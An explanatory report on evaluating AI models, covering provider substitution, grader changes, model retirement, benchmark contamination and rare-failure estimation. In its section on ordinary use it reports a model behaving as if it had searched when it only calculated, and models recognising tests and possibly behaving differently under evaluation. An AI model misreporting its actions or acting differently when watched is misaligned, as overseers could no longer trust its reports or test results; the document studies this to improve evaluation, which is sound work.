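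Even a tester who has the weights must decide what counts as an honest service. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, notes that honest providers use different temperatures, repetition penalties and default instructions, and adjusts the older tests to tolerate these differences. With 200 requests, neither model equality testing nor the ranking test could then detect a provider that answered 10% of requests with another model. The paper's own method allows for a shift that affects all the answers, then counts the individual answers that still look out of place. It detected the 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and its false-alarm rate on 26 honest endpoints never exceeded 7%. In one setting it never detected the substitute, an earlier model from the same family.

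None of this works for Claude, GPT-6.2 or Gemini, because outsiders don't have the weights. They can only compare a closed model's answers with its earlier ones. Gao and colleagues' test can use the service's earlier answers as its reference set. But the evaluator must have collected them before the change, and a difference doesn't show which set came from the model the provider described. If the provider was already serving a compressed version when the first answers were collected, later comparisons won't reveal it.

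When several companies host the same closed model, an evaluator can also compare answers from each service on the same day. During the 2025 faults, a large enough comparison of Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's API and on Vertex AI might have revealed a difference, but it would not have shown which service was faulty.

An evaluator of a closed model can at least use a simpler standard than *API-TAIL*. *API-TAIL* rightly aims to ignore changes such as a new default temperature, because a provider that makes one hasn't cheated anyone. But a hospital that tested a chatbot in March wants to know whether it still gives the same answers, whatever the reason for a difference.

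### A detectable change need not change a score

These tests detect any difference in the distribution of answers, but most differences don't affect whether answers meet a given criterion. A model that starts writing "the deadline is October 13" instead of "October 13 is the deadline" has changed detectably but still passes the same items. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of services with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems. The distance explained only 39% of the variation in the accuracy differences. In several cases, two services were far apart but scored about the same, often because both failed nearly every problem in different ways.

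With enough answers, a statistical test can detect a change too small to matter, so a low p-value is weak evidence that the model has changed much.

A score can also change while a monitor detects nothing. New weights usually affect the reply to "x", but it stays the same after a new filter for biology questions, a new feed of voting rules, or a different substitute model for blocked requests. Chauvin and colleagues also give the example of a provider that shortens its answers at busy times by making the end marker more likely. The first token would stay the same, but the answers might leave out the identification requirement and fail that item.

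A monitor is therefore most useful as an inexpensive alarm. The evaluator should rerun the real test whenever the alarm goes off, and also at regular intervals, and compare the scores prompt by prompt. Suppose that on 300 prompts, the new answers pass 15 that the old ones failed, and fail 12 that the old ones passed. The score has risen by 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from about −2.4 to 4.4 points. The evaluator can reasonably say that the score has not fallen by more than about 2.4 points. This is much more informative than reporting "no significant change", which a test with very few prompts would nearly always find.

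### Separating a changed model from a changed grader

A model used as a grader can also change. Suppose a chatbot scored 80% on a test in March and 75% in September, and the evaluator switched to a newer grader in between. The drop could come from the chatbot, the grader or both.

The evaluator can separate the two causes by storing every answer in March and having both graders score both sets of answers in September. The results might look like this:

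| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| March answers | 80% | 74% |
| September answers | 81% | 75% |

According to either grader, the chatbot improved by 1 point. The new grader is stricter by 6 points, and this produced the apparent fall. If $S(a,g)$ is the score that grader *g* gives to the answers *a*, the change in the published score splits into two parts:

$$S(a_2,g_2)-S(a_1,g_1)=[S(a_2,g_2)-S(a_1,g_2)]+[S(a_1,g_2)-S(a_1,g_1)]$$

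The first bracket is the change in score from the old answers to the new ones, both graded by the new grader. The second is the change in score on the old answers when the new grader replaces the old one. Here they are +1 and −6 points, which add up to −5.

The split is less clear when the two graders' scores change in opposite directions. If the new grader had given the September answers 70%, the chatbot would have improved by 1 point on the old grader's scores and declined by 4 on the new one's. Perhaps the chatbot has adopted a style that the new grader marks down, or has started making errors that the old one misses. Regrading can't settle this. The evaluator needs experts to label a random sample of answers from each month, because a grader's error rates can differ between the two sets.

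The old grader may also have changed under the same name. The evaluator can check by comparing the grader's September verdicts on the March answers with its March verdicts. Some will differ by chance, so the evaluator should also have the old grader score the same answers twice in one day to see how many verdicts normally change. If far more have changed since March, the grader has changed. Using an open model run from a saved copy as the grader avoids most of this problem. If the old grader is no longer available, the new one can still score both sets of answers, which is enough for the first bracket.

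Both graders should use the same rubric and see the two months' answers mixed together without dates. If the correct answers have changed, each set should be graded against the key that was right when the chatbot answered. A March answer that gave the correct registration deadline shouldn't count as an error just because the state moved the deadline in July.

Storing the answers also lets other people check the work. Chen, Zaharia and Zou published all their prompts and GPT-4's replies, so Narayanan and Kapoor could read the March snapshot's answer about 19997. The answer listed the possible factors and stated that none divided the number, without working through the divisions.

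## Repeating a published evaluation after the model is retired

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou stored answers from the March and June snapshots of GPT-4. OpenAI shut down the March snapshot on March 26, 2026, and scheduled the June one to follow on October 23. These dates come from *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how much published research depends on closed models. Anyone can still count how many of the stored answers about prime numbers are right. But once the June snapshot is shut down, ordinary customers won't be able to test whether another prompt would make it count happy numbers as well as the March one did, so that question about its capability will probably stay open.

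A model version is *retired* when its provider withdraws it from service. OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" once it has announced the retirement, and customers can keep using it until the shutdown date.

### Three ways to repeat a test

*Recomputing the score* means grading or counting the stored answers again. Doing so can reveal an arithmetic error, a faulty answer key or a doubtful statistical choice. It doesn't require the tested model, so it remains possible as long as somebody keeps the answers.

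*Rerunning the test* means sending the same prompts to the same snapshot with the same settings. This can show that the first answers were unusual, or that the evaluator made a mistake collecting them. Rerunning is normally impossible after the model is retired, unless another company still serves the snapshot or the provider grants special access.

*Testing a successor* means putting the same questions to a newer model. This needs only the prompts and the grading rules, so it is still possible after the old model is retired. It can show whether the conclusion holds for the new model, but not whether the old score was right.

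*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) shows how much a model's recommended replacement can differ from it. The hosting company Groq recommends GPT-OSS 120B as a replacement for Llama 3.3 70B, so Ku compared the two models' decisions on 50 cases that Siddiqui had earlier asked several models to approve or decline. They differed on 19 cases, with Llama approving 23 and GPT-OSS only 6. Run-to-run variation can't explain this, because decisions hardly ever changed when Siddiqui repeated a case. The settings might explain part of it, since GPT-OSS had a limit of 900 tokens per answer and Llama only 120. GPT-OSS's decisions therefore can't be used to find out what Llama would have decided, though the differences don't make Llama's 23 approvals wrong.

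The same problem affects retired graders. *CARE-MH* (Sprigler, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tried to repeat a test of mental-health chatbots whose original graders, GPT-4 Turbo and an early Gemini Pro, were no longer available. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same stored answers instead. Scores fell on nearly every measure, most of all for empathy and active listening. If an evaluator stores only the answers, a new grader can't confirm the old score. If the evaluator also stores each of the original grader's verdicts, readers can check the old total and see where the two graders disagree.

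### How much published research depends on retired models

Dong's group examined 74,029 papers published since 2018 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics, as it stood on June 24, 2026. The group gave each paper, without its bibliography, to an open model, Gemma 4 31B, which listed the models that the researchers had actually run, with a supporting quotation for each. The group then matched closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to the release and retirement dates in the companies' records.

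The extraction seems reliable. When the researchers checked 425 extracted models in 100 papers by hand, 94.6% were correct, and a second model agreed with 96.7% of the extractions. The hand check started from the models Gemma had listed, so it is little help in estimating how many Gemma missed.

| Finding | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that ran a closed model from the three companies | 20,575 | 100% |
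| Of these, used at least one deprecated version | 14,723 | 71.6% |
| Of these, used at least one version already shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| Of these, had lost every such model | 1,348 | 6.6% |
| Mentions of closed models that named an exact snapshot | 7,909 of 56,359 | 14.0% |

Some of the papers in the 34.3% may still be partly repeatable, since a paper that compared six models may have lost only one of them. But the share is probably much higher now, because the count stops in June and OpenAI had scheduled more shutdowns for October 23. Those were the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 and the January 2024 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4 alone appears in 6,513 of the papers.

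Dong and colleagues' figures could be too low or too high. They call the figures lower bounds because they left out names that they couldn't date, such as plain "ChatGPT". But about four fifths of the mentions that they did date give only a family name such as "GPT-4", and they assigned each family one retirement date, although its snapshots can retire months apart. OpenAI, for example, scheduled the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o to retire in October 2026 and the two later ones in January 2027. A paper's model can therefore look retired when it is still running, or the reverse. The 14% doesn't depend on the family dates, and it is arguably more worrying, because a researcher who doesn't know the snapshot can't be sure of rerunning the right model even while it is available.

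Biomedical research has a similar problem. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) found 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. In 41.6% of them, the provider had retired the model by the time of publication or was due to do so within two years. In 256 cases, the model was already retired when the paper appeared. A third of the 172 papers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after its retirement.

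The two audits differ in how long they can be repeated. Wolfrath and colleagues extracted the names with GPT-4o's August 2024 snapshot, which OpenAI will shut down on January 14, 2027. Dong's group used a downloaded model and published the exact version of its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the extraction, which took about 90 hours of processing on a high-end graphics chip.

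Models rarely last as long as the research that relies on them. Ku and Siddiqui report that 22 models from three providers had a median of 16 months between release and retirement, with a range of 4 to 40 months. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documents for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months, but neither rule requires anyone to keep the model running.

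### What happened when researchers tried

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software*, tried to repeat studies from two 2024 software-engineering conferences. They reviewed 85 articles, 69 of which used OpenAI's models. Eighteen of those 69 appeared to include complete code and data, and the researchers tried to reproduce all 18. They could run only five, and they reproduced two of those in part and three not at all. Dong and colleagues cite this work as showing that none of 85 studies could be fully reproduced, but Angermeir and colleagues attempted only 18.

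Retired models blocked or limited about five of the 18 attempts. Missing files affected six attempts, and unspecified versions of other software also affected six. The original researchers could therefore have prevented most of the problems. Retirement was the only obstacle specific to commercial language models, and Angermeir and colleagues could not work around it.

Even the five that ran were not all true reruns. One study had reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other languages. In 15 new runs, the success rate was about 46% to 55%. The original article didn't say which version of GPT-4 it had used, so Angermeir's group chose the June 2023 snapshot. The gap could come from a different model, a different set-up or an error in the first study. Anyone with the original translations could narrow this down by running them and counting how many worked.

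Another study had found that adding facts about a program to the prompt improved the model's summaries of it. On the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that Angermeir's group used, the added facts still helped slightly for Java but made the summaries worse for Python and PHP. This matters more than a changed score because the study was meant to recommend a way of writing prompts, and its recommendation failed on what was possibly just a newer version of the same model.

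### A study that lost its models within weeks

Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, measured whether models gave the same description of a prompt's structure when asked repeatedly. He collected the data through one company's hosting service between May 30 and June 11, 2026. When he checked again on August 17, the service no longer offered ten of the 15 models he had named, including four of the eight in his ranking. The company had withdrawn three on June 16 and seven on July 15. All eight ranked models were open, so somebody with a copy of the weights and enough hardware could still run them, though not necessarily with the same software and settings.

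Sarkar had kept 293 raw outputs, which let him check his conclusions without rerunning the models. His ranking depended on how he combined repeated measurements, and a second, equally reasonable rule changed the results for four of the eight models. He also compared the outputs with the correct structures and found that the most consistent models were not always the most accurate.

An earlier version of the study called DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models inaccessible because requests to them failed. Sarkar later noticed that his software stopped waiting for a response after 60 seconds, which is too short for some models that reason at length. He suspects that this caused the failures, but he couldn't test it because the models were no longer available, so he withdrew the claim. Stored answers can't settle such a question because failed requests produce none, so an evaluator should also log failed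 requests, with the error message and the waiting time.

### What each remedy preserves

| Remedy | What it preserves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a dated snapshot | Rerunning, until retirement | Almost nothing |
| Storing prompts and settings | Testing a successor | Little, unless the questions must stay secret |
| Storing raw answers and verdicts | Recomputing, indefinitely | Storage, and removing private or dangerous material |
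| Testing an open-weight model alongside | Rerunning that model only | Hardware and a second round of grading |
| Longer access for researchers | Rerunning, and new questions to the old model | Grows with every model that the provider keeps running |

An evaluation should always name the dated snapshot it tested and the company that served it. This takes only a few words, and retirement dates differ between companies. Claude Sonnet 3.7 left Anthropic's own services on February 19, 2026, but stayed longer on Google Cloud. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, yet it announced GPT-4o's January shutdown only three months ahead. Preview models may get as little as two weeks' notice. The notice period is the last chance to run the old and new models on the same questions, on the same days and with the same grader. An evaluator who plans to compare results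 across years should budget for these runs.

*Stored prompts and raw answers* offer the most value for the money. Dong and colleagues describe a hypothetical study whose 45,000 answers, at about ten tokens each, would fill roughly two megabytes. The main expense is checking the files for personal details or dangerous instructions. Developers can train on published questions, which can make the test unreliable for later models, so an evaluator may prefer to leave some questions with an archive that grants access on request. The files should also be kept somewhere other than the provider's site. OpenAI scheduled its prompt storage service and its evaluation tools to shut down on November 30, 2026.

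An *open-weight model tested alongside* is a model with published weights that answers the same questions as the closed model. It serves as a control, though it can't show what the closed model would have answered. Suppose the open model scores 70% in both the original test and a repeat three years later, while the closed model's successor scores ten points below the closed model's original score. The questions and the grader are then unlikely to be the cause. If the open model's score has also fallen by ten points, the questions and the grader are the first things to check. *MUIAnno* (2026), a benchmark about understanding phone screens, includes open models partly for this reason, although it queried them through hosted services. As Sarkar's case shows, the evaluator needs to save a copy of the weights and run the test on that copy. This can be expensive for the largest models, but a smaller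 one will do as a control if it gets a fair share of the questions right.

*Longer access* is the only remedy that lets a researcher run new prompts on a retired closed model. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the best-known case. Anthropic retired that model on January 5, 2026, but kept it on Claude.ai for paying users and offers it through the API on request. Anthropic says it intends to grant API access liberally, but it doesn't promise to keep other models available, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models served. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, with prices available on request. In both cases, the provider decides who can check its model. Anthropic has also committed to preserving model weights, which keeps future access possible but doesn't let outsiders test the models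 now.

An evaluator who can afford only one of these measures beyond naming the snapshot should save the raw answers. They allow only recomputation, but the provider can't withdraw them, and an evaluator who doesn't save them can't get them again after the model is retired.

### The record to publish

Dong and colleagues propose a reporting checklist that covers the exact model version, the access date, the prompts, the settings and the number of runs. For models on a provider's servers, it also includes the retirement status and a plan for what others can repeat after retirement. None of the four existing checklists they compared includes these last two items.

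A checklist shows only that the materials exist. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) examined 640 papers and found that the badges conferences award for sharing code and data don't guarantee that the code will run. Angermeir's group found that about half the articles with a "reusable" badge no longer met its requirements a year later. Before publication, someone outside the project should try to recompute the score from the files alone.

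The record below is for an invented test of an invented model. It covers the checklist's main items and adds the grading.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | Share of answers that give the correct voter registration deadline |
| Model | ExampleChat 4, snapshot of September 1, 2026 |
| Access | Provider's own API, US servers, October 5 to 7, 2026; no system prompt, search or memory |
| Settings | Temperature 1, medium reasoning effort, at most 2,000 tokens |
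| Questions | 300, each asked three times in separate conversations; full text published |
| Stored answers | All 900, with the time and the model name returned; log of 11 failed requests, all repeated successfully |
| Answer key | State election offices' deadlines as of October 1, 2026, with saved copies of the pages |
| Grader | Open-weight model run from a saved copy; prompt, verdicts and supporting quotations published |
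| Human check | Election officials judged 200 randomly chosen answers and passed 158; the grader passed 160 of the same 200 |
| Result | 80% passed by the grader; 79% after correction, with a 95% interval of about 74% to 84% |
| Comparison model | Open-weight model run from a saved copy, same questions and grader: 68% before correction |
| Retirement status | In service on October 7, 2026; no shutdown date announced |
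| After retirement | Score can be recomputed; exact rerun impossible; comparison model can be rerun |
| Cost | $9 for the closed model, 14 hours of officials' time |

Suppose the provider retires the snapshot in 2028, and an election lawyer then shows that the answer key had the wrong deadline for 12 questions. Anyone can regrade the 36 stored answers to those questions. If the grader had failed all 36 and all were correct, the model's pass rate rises from 80% to 84%. If the lawyer argues instead that the model would have done better with web search switched on, no one can check this from the record, because no one asked the model those questions with search on before it was retired.

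## What a finite set of answers can show

The invented record for ExampleChat 4 holds 900 answers to 300 questions about voter registration deadlines. After correction for the grader's mistakes, 79% of the answers are right. Suppose also that none of the 900 recommends a party or candidate. A newspaper could draw at least five claims from this record, but each needs premises that the answers don't supply.

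| Claim | Premises beyond the recorded answers |
|---|---|
| ExampleChat 4 once gave a wrong deadline | The record is genuine and complete, and the answer key is right |
| It gets 21% of these questions wrong | The answers are typical of what the model says to these questions, and the grader's error rates are known |
| It gets 21% wrong in ordinary use | Voters also ask similar questions, through a similar product |
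| It is better than a rival | Both models had the same questions, conditions and grading, the questions favour neither, and the gap is too large to be chance |
| It never recommends a candidate | No other question, on any occasion, would produce a recommendation |

### One answer, and a rate on a fixed list

One wrong answer proves that ExampleChat 4 can give a wrong deadline. This proof is most likely to fail because the record is incomplete. A screenshot can leave out an earlier message that asked the chatbot to pretend it was 2022, or a saved instruction with the same effect. A log of the whole conversation, with the settings and the time, removes most of this doubt. But a single answer is almost no evidence of how often the error occurs.

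"The model gets 21% of these questions wrong" is a claim about a fixed list, so its truth doesn't depend on how the evaluator chose the questions. Its weakest premise is usually that the grader marked the answers correctly, which an evaluator can test with human labels. This makes an error rate on a fixed list the easiest kind to defend, but it is also the least useful kind because voters don't take their questions from the list.

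### From a list of prompts to ordinary use

The failure rate in ordinary use depends on what people ask. If $w_j$ is the share of users' questions that belong to type *j*, and $f_j$ is the failure rate on that type, the overall rate is

$$F = \sum_j w_j f_j$$

Suppose ExampleChat 4 gets 5% of questions about online registration wrong and 45% of questions about registration by mail. A test with 60% online questions and 40% mail questions gives a failure rate of 21%. If 90% of voters' questions are about online registration and 10% are about mail, the failure rate in ordinary use is 9%. Adding more test questions in the same proportions would make the 21% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 9%.

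Evaluators often choose hard prompts because they are good at exposing faults, but the resulting failure rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted several kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and compared the rates with those after the release. Where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. A set of prompts chosen because earlier models had failed on them predicted it in 7 of 13, which is close to chance.

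Even representative prompts can give misleading results if the test conditions differ from those in the product. A simulation by Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator, while behaving as if it had run a search, 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

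Test prompts also tend to look like tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort records into tests and real use, it labelled 99% to 100% of the records from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5% of real conversations. If a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test, its score won't carry over to ordinary use, however many prompts the evaluator adds.

Outside evaluators don't have ChatGPT's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the simulation with about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with OpenAI's private data. The predicted rates were off by a factor of about three on average. Estimates that rough can distinguish a failure that happens once in 1,000 replies from one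 that happens once in 100,000, but not a rate of 21% from one of 9%.

Prediction errors were about 37 times as large for failures connected with tools and long tasks. A few very large errors probably account for much of that figure, because 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it offers few chances for these failures to occur. Only OpenAI could run the comparison with private data, and it did so only for its own models, so outsiders don't know how well WildChat predicts failure rates for Claude or Gemini.

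IFPG's election study used Google's autocomplete suggestions as an easier way to approximate what voters ask. This is better than inventing questions, but people may ask a chatbot different questions than they type into a search engine. They can also ask a chatbot follow-up questions, which a list of single prompts leaves out.

### Does the test measure what its name promises?

An evaluator might report that ExampleChat 4 "has poor knowledge of election law". This claim goes beyond a rate, because it describes a quality that nobody can observe directly. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the quality the test is supposed to measure.

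In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the benchmark papers, 78% defined the quality their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that the test was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or gave estimates of uncertainty.

One example is AIME, an American mathematics exam that evaluators often reuse for models. Students take it without calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with. The questions are a fair sample of exam questions, but they underrepresent arithmetic with large, awkward numbers, so a model's score on AIME doesn't predict how it handles such numbers.

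Since the 1950s, psychologists have used two checks of whether a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies them to language models. *Convergent validity* means that scores on different tests of the same quality rise and fall together. *Discriminant validity* means that those scores are less closely related to scores on tests of other qualities.

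Suppose an evaluator gives the deadline test to 20 chatbots. The scores correlate at 0.4 with scores on another test of election law, and at 0.9 with scores on a test of following formatting instructions. The deadline test is then probably measuring whether chatbots write dates in the form the scoring software expects. An evaluator who tests only one chatbot can't run this check, but can read the failed answers to see whether the facts were wrong or only the format.

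### Better than a rival: the decline of SWE-bench Verified

Giving two models the same questions reduces the role of chance in the comparison, but it can't remove an advantage that one model has on those particular questions. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of programming ability, had this problem and several others.

Each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified gives a model the code of an open-source Python project and a description of something to fix. The model writes a change, and software runs tests that the model hasn't seen. OpenAI presented the benchmark in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) as a more reliable version of an older one. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the older benchmark, and OpenAI removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

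In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many tests reject correct solutions. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. For example, one problem's tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses a different name fails.

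The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones a strong model struggled with and where faulty tests would be concentrated. The audit found faulty tests in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, so little room was left to measure real progress.

The second reason is *contamination*: the models had seen test material during training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. The model could not plausibly have guessed the comment, so this single answer is strong evidence of contamination. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that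 OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description.

These findings undermine the premise that the questions favour neither model. If one developer's training data included more of the fixes, its model could score higher without being better at programming. OpenAI's method can prove that a model was trained on a problem, but it can't prove that a model wasn't, since a model may have learned from a fix without being able to reproduce it. The method also doesn't show how many points each model gained from such training.

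Passing the tests also meant less than many readers assumed. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who wrote each one. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for their inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted). METR adds that the models had one attempt and no feedback, so the result doesn't show that they couldn't write acceptable code.

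Some of these faults therefore pushed scores down and others pushed them up, by unknown amounts that probably differ between models. Changes to the test software can also shift scores. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the benchmark by the research group Epoch AI, reports that scores rose significantly after the group upgraded its software in February 2026. A difference between one model's January score and another's March score could therefore be due to the upgrade.

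OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of these problems were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the broken problems reject correct work, and others accept incomplete work.

### No failures in 300 answers

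No finite test can prove that ExampleChat 4 never recommends a candidate, since the next question might be the one that produces a recommendation. A clean test can only put a limit on how common the failure is. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

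By the *rule of three*, an evaluator who sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

Here *n* is the 300 questions, not the 900 answers, because repeated answers to the same question are not independent trials. The limit also applies only to uses that resemble the trials. If the model has no failures on questions about deadlines, that does not limit how often it might fail when users ask whom to vote for.

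The grader also has to recognise failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises that when a study finds no side effects, readers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If a grader catches only one failure in five, finding none in 300 answers puts the upper bound on the true failure rate at 5% instead of 1%.

A limit of 1% leaves room for many failures in a product with a million conversations a day:

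| True failure rate | Chance that 300 answers include no failure | Failures per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 10 |

A 300-prompt test would therefore almost certainly miss a failure that users of the product meet about ten times a day. That frequency may be tolerable for wrong deadlines, but not for instructions for suicide. An evaluator would need 300,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. To measure its rate with a standard error of one tenth of that rate, the evaluator would need 10 million answers, as Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*.

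Researchers run into this limit. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 runs per model typically produced no failures, and that measuring the rates directly would have taken a few hundred thousand runs. Williams and colleagues warn that even a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations (the chance of missing it is about 90%).

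### Estimating failures too rare to see

Researchers have found ways to learn about rare failures from smaller samples, but each of them adds a premise.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a prompt which produces a safe answer once may produce a harmful one on the hundredth try. They estimate each prompt's probability of producing the harmful behaviour, then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the set of prompts gets larger. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only the riskiest 1 in *n* prompts reach, they assume that for large *n*

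$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

and fit *C* and *k* to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood.

Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts produce harmful answers at least 1% of the time, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 10% of the time. If $Q$ is the minimum rate for the riskiest 1 in *n* prompts, then $-\ln Q$ has halved from 4.6 to 2.3. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in *n*, the riskiest 1 in 10,000 prompts will produce harmful answers at least 32% of the time, and the riskiest 1 in 100,000 at least 56%. An evaluator who had tested only 1,000 prompts could predict that a much larger set would include one that produces harmful answers more than half the time.

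Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for events nobody had seen, but the margin is wide, since a forecast of 1 in 10,000 could mean a true value anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

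The weakest premise is that the test prompts come from the same mix as later prompts. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the mix changes, although people who try to misuse a model will change their prompts when the old ones fail. They also extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000.

Cost is a further obstacle for an outsider. Most of the experiments used token probabilities, which give a prompt's risk in a single query. With text alone, the researchers needed at least 100 answers per prompt. At that rate, testing 900 prompts takes 90,000 answers, the same number as asking all 90,000 prompts once, so the method saves money only on forecasts that cover more than 90,000 prompts.

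Kim and colleagues use a different approach that needs only text. They took school mathematics problems, turned the names and numbers into blanks, and generated about 100,000 versions of each problem. The failures clustered heavily. On one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of the small model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Their software finds such clusters from early failures, asks more questions there, and then corrects for having done so. If a prompt *i* has probability $P_i$ in the original mix and $Q_i$ in the new one, and $f_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate from *N* prompts is

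$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Suppose a chatbot gives wrong deadlines for only one of a state's 100 counties, and does so 10% of the time. If questions are spread evenly across the counties, the overall failure rate is 0.1%, and a test of 1,000 questions would find about one failure. If the evaluator instead asks half of the 1,000 questions about that county, the test would find about 50. The county's share of the questions has risen from 1% to 50%, so each failure is given a weight of one fiftieth. The estimated overall rate is still about 0.1%, but it is much more precise.

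In the best case, this method reduced the number of answers needed by a factor of 156. It also distinguished between models that would score about the same on an ordinary test. With a majority vote over 16 runs, two models were both right more than 99.9% of the time, but their failure rates were 0.025% and 0.061%. The method needs some initial failures to find more, so Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare. It also works best when software can generate and check endless variants of a problem, which is easier for arithmetic than for medical advice.

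*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses as few as 200 queries to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. The method works in stages, each with a higher length threshold. If one prompt in ten produces an answer of more than 1,000 tokens, one in ten of those answers exceeds 2,000, and one in ten of those exceeds 4,000, then one prompt in 1,000 produces an answer of more than 4,000 tokens. At each stage, the software makes small changes to the prompts that produced the longest answers.

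Eshra and colleagues generate prompts from random numbers by a mathematical rule. The resulting probability applies to those artificial prompts, and they warn against reading it as the rate in real use. Their method is therefore better for comparing models than for making predictions about users. Outsiders can't use some other methods. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) needs only 500 samples to measure harmful answers that occur about once in 10,000 tries, but its method has to alter the model's internal computations.

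### When a narrow test is enough

Scores can be useful when a decision needs only a narrow claim, as many do. Suppose a state election office wants a chatbot on its website to answer only questions about the registration deadline in each of 100 counties for each of three methods. The office can test all 300 questions, so it doesn't have to assume that they represent any others. It still has to check different wordings and repeat the test when the product or the deadlines change.

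Bean and colleagues similarly judge that GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, is a generally valid test of that subject. They ask for more clarity when people interpret it as a test of logical reasoning. METR likewise says its findings are no reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models.

A test with known flaws can also settle a decision when the result is far from the threshold. If the election office requires a chatbot to get 95% of deadlines right, ExampleChat 4's score of 79% (interval 74% to 84%) rules it out. A few faulty questions or a slightly harsh grader wouldn't close that gap. If the model had scored 96%, the same flaws could have changed the decision, and the office would need more questions and more human checks before putting the chatbot on its website.

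## What answers alone cannot settle, and what deeper access adds

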